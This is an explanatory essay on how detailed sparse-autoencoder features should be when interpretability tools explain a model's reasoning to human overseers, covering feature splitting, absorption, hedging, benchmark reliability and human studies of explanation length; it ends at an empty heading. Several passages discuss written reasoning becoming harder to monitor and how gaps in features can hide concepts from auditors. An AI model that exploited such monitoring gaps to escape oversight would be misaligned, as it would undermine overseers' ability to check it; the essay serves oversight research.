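# How detailed should the concepts be when an AI model's reasoning is explained to human overseers?

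## What is being chosen when an explanation is given a level of detail?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Interpretability researchers try to describe these transformations in terms a person can check. One widely used method breaks the numbers into learned concepts, such as "mathematics" or "Korean text", and explains an answer by naming the concepts that were active when the model produced it. Those concepts can be few and broad or many and narrow. This is usually called granularity, a term that covers several different choices that are easy to confuse.

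These explanations are for overseers: auditors who investigate a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, safety reviewers at a developer or a government body, and AI agents that do part of the reading for either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides the work of oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Overseers decide whether to release a model, whether to investigate a flagged conversation further, and whether a theory about why a model misbehaved is right. If the theory is wrong, a fix based on it may leave the behaviour in place.

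Overseers have largely relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but that text is becoming a poorer guide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, with no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested managed only problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, and names activations as something else to monitor.

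### From activations to a dictionary

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Each number is the output of one artificial neuron, but trying to read an activation by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The standard hypothesis for such mixtures is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

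If that is right, we should look for a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list. Each learned direction is called a feature. The full set of features learned for a model or a layer is its dictionary, and the dictionary's width is the number of features it contains.

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, give its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

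$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by $W_{enc}$, a table of learned weights with $M$ rows and $n$ columns, and adds $b_{enc}$, a list of $M$ learned offsets. This gives $M$ scores, one for each feature. $M$ is the width of the dictionary and is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ then removes the low scores. In *Gemma Scope 2*, each feature has its own learned threshold, and $\sigma$ leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. The result is $f(x)$, a list of $M$ feature values, nearly all of them zero. A feature is active, or fires, when its value is above zero.

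The decoder reconstructs the original activation from the feature values. It uses $W_{dec}$, a second table of learned weights with $n$ rows and $M$ columns, in which column $i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, then sums the results and $b_{dec}$, a list of $n$ offsets, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and thresholds to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

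$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, known as L0, counts the active features, and each one adds $\lambda$ to the total. A higher $\lambda$ makes the description shorter but less accurate. Older SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, penalise the sum of the feature values instead of the count, but the trade-off is the same.

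### How a feature gets its label

The loss has no term for meaning, so training yields directions identified only by number, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. People can do this for a few dozen of these features, but dictionaries now contain millions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a pipeline that uses language models to do it.

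The procedure in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, is typical. An AI model reads passages that made the feature fire, mostly the strongest cases, with the triggering tokens marked, and writes a short description, which is the label. An AI judge (GPT-4o mini) then receives the label and fourteen unmarked passages: two of the strongest cases, two from a weighted sample of the other cases, and ten at random. The judge predicts which passages make the feature fire, and its accuracy is the label's score. According to *SAEBench*, Paulo and colleagues found that AI judgements in this setting correlate with human ones.

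A test like this is a weak check on how broad a label ought to be. If a feature fires only on algebra and the AI model labels it "mathematics", the judge will score that label as highly as "algebra" unless the ten random passages happen to include some geometry. *SAGE* (2025) reports that labels written in a single pass are often not validated against the feature's behaviour, and that they miss features that respond to several distinct patterns. *SAGE* instead uses an AI agent that proposes several explanations and revises them over repeated trials. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. An overseer usually reads the label and seldom examines the feature, so a loose label makes an explanation coarser even when the feature is narrow.

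### Transcoders, attribution graphs and supernodes

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates one step of the computation. It takes the input to an MLP layer (the part of each model layer that processes each token separately) and uses readable features to approximate the MLP layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

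An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens and the active features, but others represent possible outputs and whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Each arrow represents a direct effect and has a number for its strength.

A supernode is a group of features in such a graph that the reader sees as one concept. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and found three features that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They merged the three into one supernode because only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt.

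### Four choices under one word

Suppose a model is asked for the width of a rectangle that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and covers 40 square metres. The right answer is 5 metres, but the model answers 8, which is the length, and a reviewer wants to know why. The problem needs some geometry (area is length times width) and some algebra (solving for the unknown width). An explanation could mention either, both, or, less specifically, just "mathematics".

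The first choice is the dictionary's width, meaning how many features it has. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates feature splitting with a "math" feature that may split into features such as "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows. If a model answers a geometry question incorrectly, a small dictionary shows the reviewer that the model was processing mathematics, which is enough to rule out that it took the question for something else entirely. With a larger dictionary, the reviewer may see both algebra and geometry, and can start to ask whether the model failed to solve the equation or solved it and reported the wrong side. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model, Ameisen and colleagues used from 300,000 to 30 million features across all layers.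 No width in these ranges is the natural one, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice subjective and advises trying several.

The number of features that may be active at once is set separately from the dictionary's width, which is its total number of features. McDougall and colleagues control the number of active features by penalising its squared difference from a target. At selected layers, they offer sparse autoencoders with widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million, and targets of 10, 50 and 150. A dictionary can therefore contain a million concepts and still describe each activation with about ten.

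In the rectangle problem, those ten features have to account for everything in the activation, including the language of the text, the form of a question and the units of length. "Geometry" may not be among them even though the dictionary contains it. With a target of 150, it is more likely to appear, but among many weaker features that a reader has to sort through.

The number of active features also affects what each feature means. Chanin and colleagues took features that seemed to track the first letter of a word and checked them against the actual spelling. In dictionaries with few active features, such a feature tended to be right when it fired but missed many words that began with its letter. With many active features, it missed fewer of these words but fired on more words that began with other letters. Some of the misses come from feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails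 to fire because a narrower one fires instead. For example, "mathematics" could fail to fire on our rectangle because "algebra" fires in its place.

Many users rely on ready-made choices for both settings. The model card of Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one of the Gemma 3 sets, generally recommends that researchers use a width of 64,000 or 256,000 with 30 to 60 active features. This is the developers' rule of thumb, and the card adds that the best number of active features may vary with the use.

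Analysts group features after training, often for one prompt at a time. They can merge "algebra" and "geometry" into a supernode called "mathematics" if the reviewer only needs to know that the model treated the text as a mathematics problem, but not if the reviewer needs to know which of the two went wrong. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls a set of features that tend to fire together a "feature family", but even such a ready-made group may not suit a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features by the contexts in which they fire and sometimes by their effects on the output or their links to other features, depending on the claim they wanted to make. They also tried automatic clustering, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. A supernode therefore reflects a person's judgement about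 what matters, which a reader who sees only the finished diagram may not realise.

A supernode called "mathematics" also differs from a "mathematics" feature in a small dictionary, although the two look identical on the page. An analyst can open only the supernode to find algebra and geometry inside.

The last choice is how many concepts to show the reader. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features for each token, and millions of arrows between nodes even for short prompts. Removing the least influential nodes typically cuts their number by a factor of ten but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, which they say is too much to interpret at once, so a person or a rule has to select which concepts to show. The reviewer of the rectangle problem might see "mathematics" alone, or "algebra" and "geometry",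 or those two with a dozen others ranked by influence. If the list stops before "geometry", the reviewer cannot tell whether the concept was missing from the dictionary, inactive, merged into a group or cut for length.

A request for a "more detailed" explanation is ambiguous because it could refer to the dictionary's width, the number of active features, how features are grouped, or the length of the final list. An explanation built from a million-feature dictionary can be a diagram of three boxes, while one built from 16,000 features can list 150 fairly broad concepts. Width and the number of active features are fixed in training, so changing either means training another SAE or finding one that already exists. Grouping and list length can be changed until the explanation reaches the overseer, and an interactive display can let the overseer change them after that.

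### Three candidate answers

An explanation can use broad features, either taken from a small dictionary or made by grouping narrow ones. The reviewer then reads "mathematics" and a handful of similarly broad concepts.

Another option is to use narrow features from a wide dictionary and show the overseer the distinctions it contains. "Algebra" and "geometry" then stay separate and may be divided further. For example, algebra may split into equations and inequalities, and geometry into areas and angles.

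The remaining candidate is a task-built dictionary, which researchers train, select or label for a single domain or oversight question. Leask and colleagues suggest something similar when they advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, but a task-built dictionary can also differ from a general one in its training text and labels. For the rectangle problem, it might be built from school mathematics alone, with features for setting up an equation, solving it and matching the solution to the quantity in the question.

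## Is there a correct set of concepts to find, and what do narrow and broad features miss?

If a language model computes with one definite set of concepts, the right level of detail is a fact to discover, and a dictionary is good to the extent that it matches that set. Leask and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that SAEs might find a model's "true features" if the dictionary was large enough. An overseer with such a dictionary could trust that its concepts were the model's own and not a side effect of the settings used to train the SAE.

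Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

Feature splitting was an early reason to doubt that a canonical set of features exists. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary they found three: one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text. This alone does not rule out a canonical set, because the small dictionary may have been too coarse, and splitting might stop once the dictionary is large enough. To find out, we need to know what the extra features in a larger dictionary contribute.

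### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a method for this called SAE stitching. They applied it to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and to two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B. It works on a pair of dictionaries, one smaller and one larger:

1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, find the feature in the smaller one whose direction is most similar. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
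2. If the best match falls below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 Small), treat the feature as new. Otherwise, treat it as a refined version of something the smaller dictionary already has.
3. Add the new features to the smaller dictionary. The reconstruction should improve, because they carry information that was missing.
4. Swap in the refined features, and take out the old features they resemble. Adding them without removing the old ones tends to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represents the same information twice.

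These steps turn the smaller dictionary into the larger one. The threshold is a shortcut, because nobody could test every combination of features. The team chose it after looking at the data, and needed a lower threshold of 0.4 for Gemma.

Both kinds of feature appeared. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, and adding them cut the reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. If an explanation from a small dictionary never mentions a concept, an overseer can't conclude that the model didn't use it.

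Some of the refined features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty rewards the second arrangement even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square". A narrow feature in a wide dictionary may therefore be a distinction the model uses, or only a combination that made the description shorter.

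### Taking features apart

To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on the features of another SAE, which they call meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE expresses each feature's direction as a sum of more basic directions, or meta-features. They used one to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 Small dictionary with about four of 2,304 meta-features.

Many narrow features look like sums of broader ones. The main example is a feature for Albert Einstein, which broke down into meta-features for scientists, Germany, famous people and words that begin with a capital E, among others. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing the meta-features with those ordinary features made the reconstruction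 only slightly worse.

The meta-SAE's sums accounted for 55.47% of the variance in the feature directions. The rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's meta-features and asking it to pick that feature's label from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The judge was an AI model and the four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The result is good evidence that many features are not atomic but weaker evidence that the meta-features are the real units, and Leask and colleagues do not claim that they are.

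### Training the same dictionary twice

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different sets of features. If there were a canonical set and training reliably found it, the two runs would agree. Work by Paulo and Belrose, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), found that SAEs learn different features even when only the random starting weights differ.

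How serious this is depends on what counts as the same feature. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, and several features can share one counterpart. Such a match suggests that two features represent related concepts, but it doesn't show that they fire on the same text.

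The explanation an overseer sees can therefore change when the developer retrains the dictionary, even though the model hasn't changed. A conclusion based on one narrow feature deserves more trust if retraining the dictionary produces that feature again.

### Why a broad feature goes silent

Absorption is a more serious problem than splitting because the reader cannot see it. The sparsity penalty causes it, and a small calculation shows how.

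Suppose the concept "algebra" never occurs without its parent concept, "mathematics". Their directions, $p$ for mathematics and $c$ for algebra, are at right angles and each have length 1. If both concepts are present at strength 1, the activation for a passage of algebra is $p + c$. An L1 penalty adds up the feature values, so it is 2 when two separate features each have a value of 1.

Now let a single feature carry both concepts. SAEs with this penalty usually hold every direction to length 1, since training could otherwise dodge the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values. The combined feature is therefore

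$$d = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\,d = p + c$$

Its value is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41 instead of 2, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Penalizing the number of active features creates the same incentive, because the count drops from two to one.

The "mathematics" feature still fires on geometry, but only the combined feature fires on algebra. The SAE loses no information about the activation, but someone reading the labels does, because the combined feature will probably be labeled "algebra" and "mathematics" will be missing from the list.

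Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in an artificial setting. They built activations from four known concepts and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one concept (the child) so that it occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. They also proved that, in a setting like this, the loss keeps falling as absorption increases. When they let the parent's strength vary, its feature fired at about a fifth of its usual value on some activations that contained the child, and not at all on others.

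They then looked for absorption in real models, using the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts with worked examples, ending in a word whose first letter the model had to supply, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the activation, on 80% of the words. They tested it on the other 20% and compared it with the SAE feature that best matched each letter. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. No SAE matched the probe's performance, so the activations contained first-letter information that the features missed.

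In one dictionary, a feature appeared to track words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it fires with the share of S words it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most S words but not on "short", where a different feature fired that responds to variants of that word. This "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the S. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short". When the researchers first took out its S component, removing the rest had little effect. For that word, the "short" feature had replaced the "starts with S" feature as the source of information about the first letter.

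Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. Some splitting, by contrast, was harmless. For example, one dictionary had one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l, and a reader who finds both can add them together.

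First letters are an unusual thing to oversee, but the researchers chose them because the answers are easy to check. Concepts such as deception have no comparable set of correct answers, so missed cases are harder to count. Suppose an auditor finds a feature labelled "requests for help with weapons". Every example the auditor opens fits the label, because the examples include only cases where the feature fired. If a narrower feature fires instead for one type of weapon, the auditor won't see that in the examples and may assume a conversation is safe because the broad feature didn't fire.

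### Narrow features miss cases too

Narrow features have gaps too, so an overseer can't simply rely on them instead of broad ones. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps by measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that resembles its own examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini passages that had made a feature fire, without any label, and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that made it fire.

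Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. For Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. Among dictionaries with the same number of features, those with more active features had higher sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell as the number of features grew in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs.

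Some of the features with gaps had looked clear. Among 1,347 features from a million-feature dictionary whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages GPT-4.1-mini wrote to imitate their examples, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the imitations were poor, human annotators, including one of the paper's authors, rated a mixture of passages without knowing where each came from. They called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to fire the feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that had fired it. This suggests that the gaps were in the features and were not caused by poor imitations.

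These averages cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues dropped features that fired too rarely to provide enough examples, and features that stopped firing on shortened text. This removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The results therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, and provide little evidence about the rare ones that might be the reason for building a million-feature dictionary.

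Low sensitivity limits what an overseer can conclude when a narrow feature doesn't fire. If "algebra" fires on the rectangle problem, the overseer learns something about that answer, but its failure to fire is weaker evidence than its label suggests. Low sensitivity also limits general claims, because studying a "harmful requests" feature that catches half of such requests shows only how the model handles that half.

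### Why a broad feature can cover two things

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but smaller dictionaries have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few features for all the concepts in the activations, it mixes concepts that tend to occur together, which they call hedging.

Its cause is the reconstruction error, the other half of the loss. Suppose there is room for only one feature. In one of the cases they analyse, the parent concept appears alone in 30% of activations and together with its child in 10%. If the feature points exactly at the parent, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the child entirely in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards the child, the error on the first group rises from 0 to 0.08 while the error on the second falls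 from 1 to 0.45. The average drops to 0.07, so training favours the tilted feature over the clean one. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the child never appears without the parent, so the tilted feature fires no more often than the clean one would.

Any correlation between two concepts can cause hedging, even if neither is the parent of the other. A strong enough sparsity penalty can sometimes prevent it when two such concepts tend to occur together. If the concepts are negatively correlated, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other.

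To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old features had been mixing in concepts that the new features now represented, they should shift along the new features' directions. The researchers compared this shift with the shift expected by chance. On Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging in every dictionary they tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, and it was much worse at 4,096 features and below. When they added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, it fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, which had contained part of the style-sheet concept.

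The single label an overseer sees on a hedged feature may cover more than one concept. Peng and colleagues describe a dictionary of about 4,000 features in which one feature fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. A dictionary of about 131,000 features had a separate feature for each. A reviewer using the smaller dictionary who saw the label "transformation" on an engineering question could easily conclude that the model was doing mathematics when it was only processing the name of a device.

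No dictionary width eliminates either absorption or hedging. *Feature Hedging* reports that Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues revived the idea that there is a correct set of concepts to find. They assume that a model represents any text by adding up a small number of features, which they call atoms, from a fixed list. From this they prove that, if the texts are varied enough, no other list can describe the representations both exactly and as efficiently. A shorter list that was still exact would sometimes need at least twice as many features to describe a single text. The proofs are computer-checked, so the remaining doubt is whether real models satisfy the assumption.

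They also prove what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary too small to hold every atom will still find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will keep those and add rarer ones, as long as the number of active features is set appropriately. If that is right, we should expect dictionaries to vary even when there is a correct set, because each captures a different portion of it.

The theory makes three predictions, which the team tested with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features:

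- **Many features should persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
- **Dictionaries trained on different data should overlap.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data, the figure was at most 15%.
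- **Parent concepts lost in mid-sized dictionaries should return in larger ones.** The team followed the feature for text that begins with "a". With 512 features, it fired on 96% of the test cases that began with "ab". With 2,048 features this fell to 24%, and with 131,072 it was back at 95%.

The third result is the most useful for oversight, since it suggests that absorption might be fixable. But the larger dictionaries also had more active features, 128 at the largest sizes and 32 at the smallest. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. The dip may therefore come more from having too few active features than from the wrong width. That fits the finding that absorption is more common when few features are active, and Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rises with the number of active features. But using more active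 features would give a person a longer list of concepts to read for each activation.

This supports the early hope only in part. About 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries did not persist, even with the same lenient matching threshold of 0.7. More importantly, both models tested were embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. Until someone does, the results of Leask and colleagues are more relevant to the systems that overseers audit, although they come from two small models and from dictionaries much smaller than the largest in use.

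Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also from October, want features to serve as "atomic interpretable units", the basic items over which an explanation distributes credit. They derive five criteria for a good set of features. Each feature should stand for one concept, and each concept should have only one feature. Together the features should cover all the relevant concepts, none should be permanently inactive, and only a few should fire on any input.

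Zhang and Wang applied these criteria to more than 600 SAEs, with particular attention to dominant features, which account for the largest share of the total feature values. An AI model wrote a description of each sampled feature, and an AI judge used it to rank three passages by how strongly the feature would fire. The judge got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others, where guessing would give about 17%. The features that contribute most to an explanation were therefore slightly harder to describe, though the gap is small and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it clearly. Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates elsewhere in the dictionary.

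Some duplicate features split one concept by context, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In one dictionary, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fired together, yet adding either one to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. In absorption, a narrower feature covers cases that a broad feature misses, but sharding may leave no broad feature at all, only pieces that each look like a complete concept. An overseer who watches one piece will miss the others.

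Their framework does not show that a correct level of detail exists. It refers to an ideal number of concepts for each layer, but people can only check whether a feature stands for one concept by comparing it with a list that someone has already written "at a stated explanatory granularity". A feature for mathematics stands for one concept if the list contains "mathematics", and for several if the list contains "algebra" and "geometry" instead.

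### Can a benchmark pick the width?

If theory cannot settle the width, a developer might train several dictionaries and keep the one with the best score. This is riskier than it looks, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), which examined six of the tests in *SAEBench*.

Two of the tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), failed badly. TPP removes the features most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks that the model's information about other categories survives. SCR checks whether removing features can undo a misleading association, such as one between doctors and men. In some standard settings, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also ran each test five times on the same dictionary of about 65,000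 features. In one TPP setting, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

Other tests were steadier. The best was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the original five. Sparse probing measures how well a handful of features can detect a known concept. This version could distinguish very different SAEs. But when Chanin compared four variants of one design, training each three times, only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant did best in each round of training.

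These comparisons varied the design and the number of active features, not the width, so they leave open whether scores can rank widths, but they do weaken some of the existing evidence. Leask and colleagues ran both TPP and sparse probing on their GPT-2 Small dictionaries. TPP scores tended to fall as width increased, which seems to favour small dictionaries, but TPP is one of the two tests Chanin advises against. In the sparse probing results, the effect of width depended on the dataset. A developer who picks a width from a single benchmark run may be misled by noise, and even a reliable average could hide that different concepts do best at different widths.

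### Does this justify choosing by purpose?

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary's width by task, and part of that advice follows directly from their evidence. If no available dictionary is complete and atomic, nobody can defend a width by saying that a dictionary of that size contains the model's true concepts. The choice needs another basis, and the natural one is what the overseer has to decide. Zhang and Wang's criteria support the same conclusion, since they too depend on first fixing a list of concepts.

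The argument would still hold if Peng and colleagues turn out to be right about language models. A complete dictionary of atoms would contain both "mathematics" and "algebra", and someone would still have to decide which to show. The purpose would determine which part of the agreed list to use, but an auditor could no longer dismiss an inconvenient feature as an accident of one dictionary.

Although there is no unique dictionary of features, a feature can still be wrong whatever the purpose. One labelled "starts with S" that misses "short" is wrong about that word, whatever the reader wants to know. The purpose can determine which errors matter most. Someone who screens conversations for harmful requests needs features that catch nearly all of them, so absorption and low sensitivity do the most damage. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer can tolerate a feature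 that misses cases elsewhere, but one that mixes two possible causes is a serious problem.

Identifying the right size for a given task is the hard part, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not do it. A benchmark score is a poor substitute unless the benchmark resembles the decision at hand. It would be better to collect cases that the concept ought to cover, including unusual ones, and check whether the feature fires on them. The spelling experiments did roughly this, but it is feasible only where someone can say independently which cases belong.

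If the choice of dictionary is left open, a developer with ten dictionaries could also, deliberately or not, present the one in which a worrying concept does not appear. Choosing the dictionary before looking at the explanation, or repeating the analysis at a second width, would limit this risk. In the rectangle problem, the conclusion that the model treated the question as mathematics would probably hold at most widths, but the conclusion that it never represented the geometry might hold at only one. A reviewer should not act on the second conclusion until the analysis of another dictionary supports it.

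## How much detail can an overseer use?

Letting more features be active closes some of the gaps in a dictionary but gives an overseer more to read. How much detail people can use is a separate question from how good the features are. Several careful experiments have tested this with explanations much simpler than SAE features, such as short sets of rules, lists of objects in a photograph and price formulas. We can't use their results to set the number of features to display, but they do show where extra detail starts to have drawbacks.

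### Longer rules and new concepts

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked people to check recommendations for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a set of rules about what an alien wanted to eat, or which medicine it needed, under various conditions. Participants read the rules, some facts about the alien and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10), their length, how often terms recurred, and the number of new concepts (one to five). One explanation introduced a new concept by defining "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used the word in a later rule.

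Of the 600 people recruited, 452 passed the practice questions and were included in the analysis. Each extra line added three to four seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about five to eight. Accuracy changed much less. In the medical version, it fell slightly as lines were added and rose slightly with more new concepts, perhaps because the harder rules made people concentrate.

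*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to two more tasks, predicting the recommendation and deciding whether a change in the facts would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367. New concepts again added the most time, about six seconds each, compared with about one second for an extra line. None of the changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but people made more mistakes on "what if" questions than on predictions. Overseers often ask "what if" questions, for example whether a model would have refused a request if the user had phrased it differently.

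The stable accuracy offers limited reassurance, because both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and dropped people who failed the practice questions. Any extra difficulty therefore mostly made answers slower. Going from one new concept to five added roughly 20 seconds to a question. For a reviewer with 1,000 flagged conversations, that is more than five extra hours, and a reviewer without that time will either skip cases or rush them.

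Both studies also found that people answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when a rule included a concept's definition instead of a name defined elsewhere. A feature label is also a name defined elsewhere, by the passages that make the feature fire. "Geometry" is easier to read than a made-up word because the reader already knows what it means, but that helps only if the feature fires on what the reader would call geometry.

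### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested explanations that were closer to the lists that SAEs produce. The explanations were for a model that classifies photographs by scene, and they gave weights to concepts such as "bed" or "sofa". Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and the weights of the ticked concepts determined which of four scenes the explanation predicted. The researchers divided the 125 participants into four groups. Three groups had 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw example photographs instead.

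| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's answer predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People took well over twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8, missed more of what was in the picture, and predicted the model's output no better. An SAE identifies the concepts itself, so people may not miss more when they read longer feature lists. But longer lists would probably still take more time if the reader checks each item against the text.

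Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations under 32 concepts, largely because of what participants preferred. When shown how explanations of 4 to 64 concepts traded simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) goes further, treating 32 as a strict upper bound and 8 as the number at which people were most accurate. But the 8-concept group led by between one and two percentage points, while individual scores in each group had a standard deviation of more than 20. The data support keeping lists short to save time, but they don't show that eight is the best number for accuracy.

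### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

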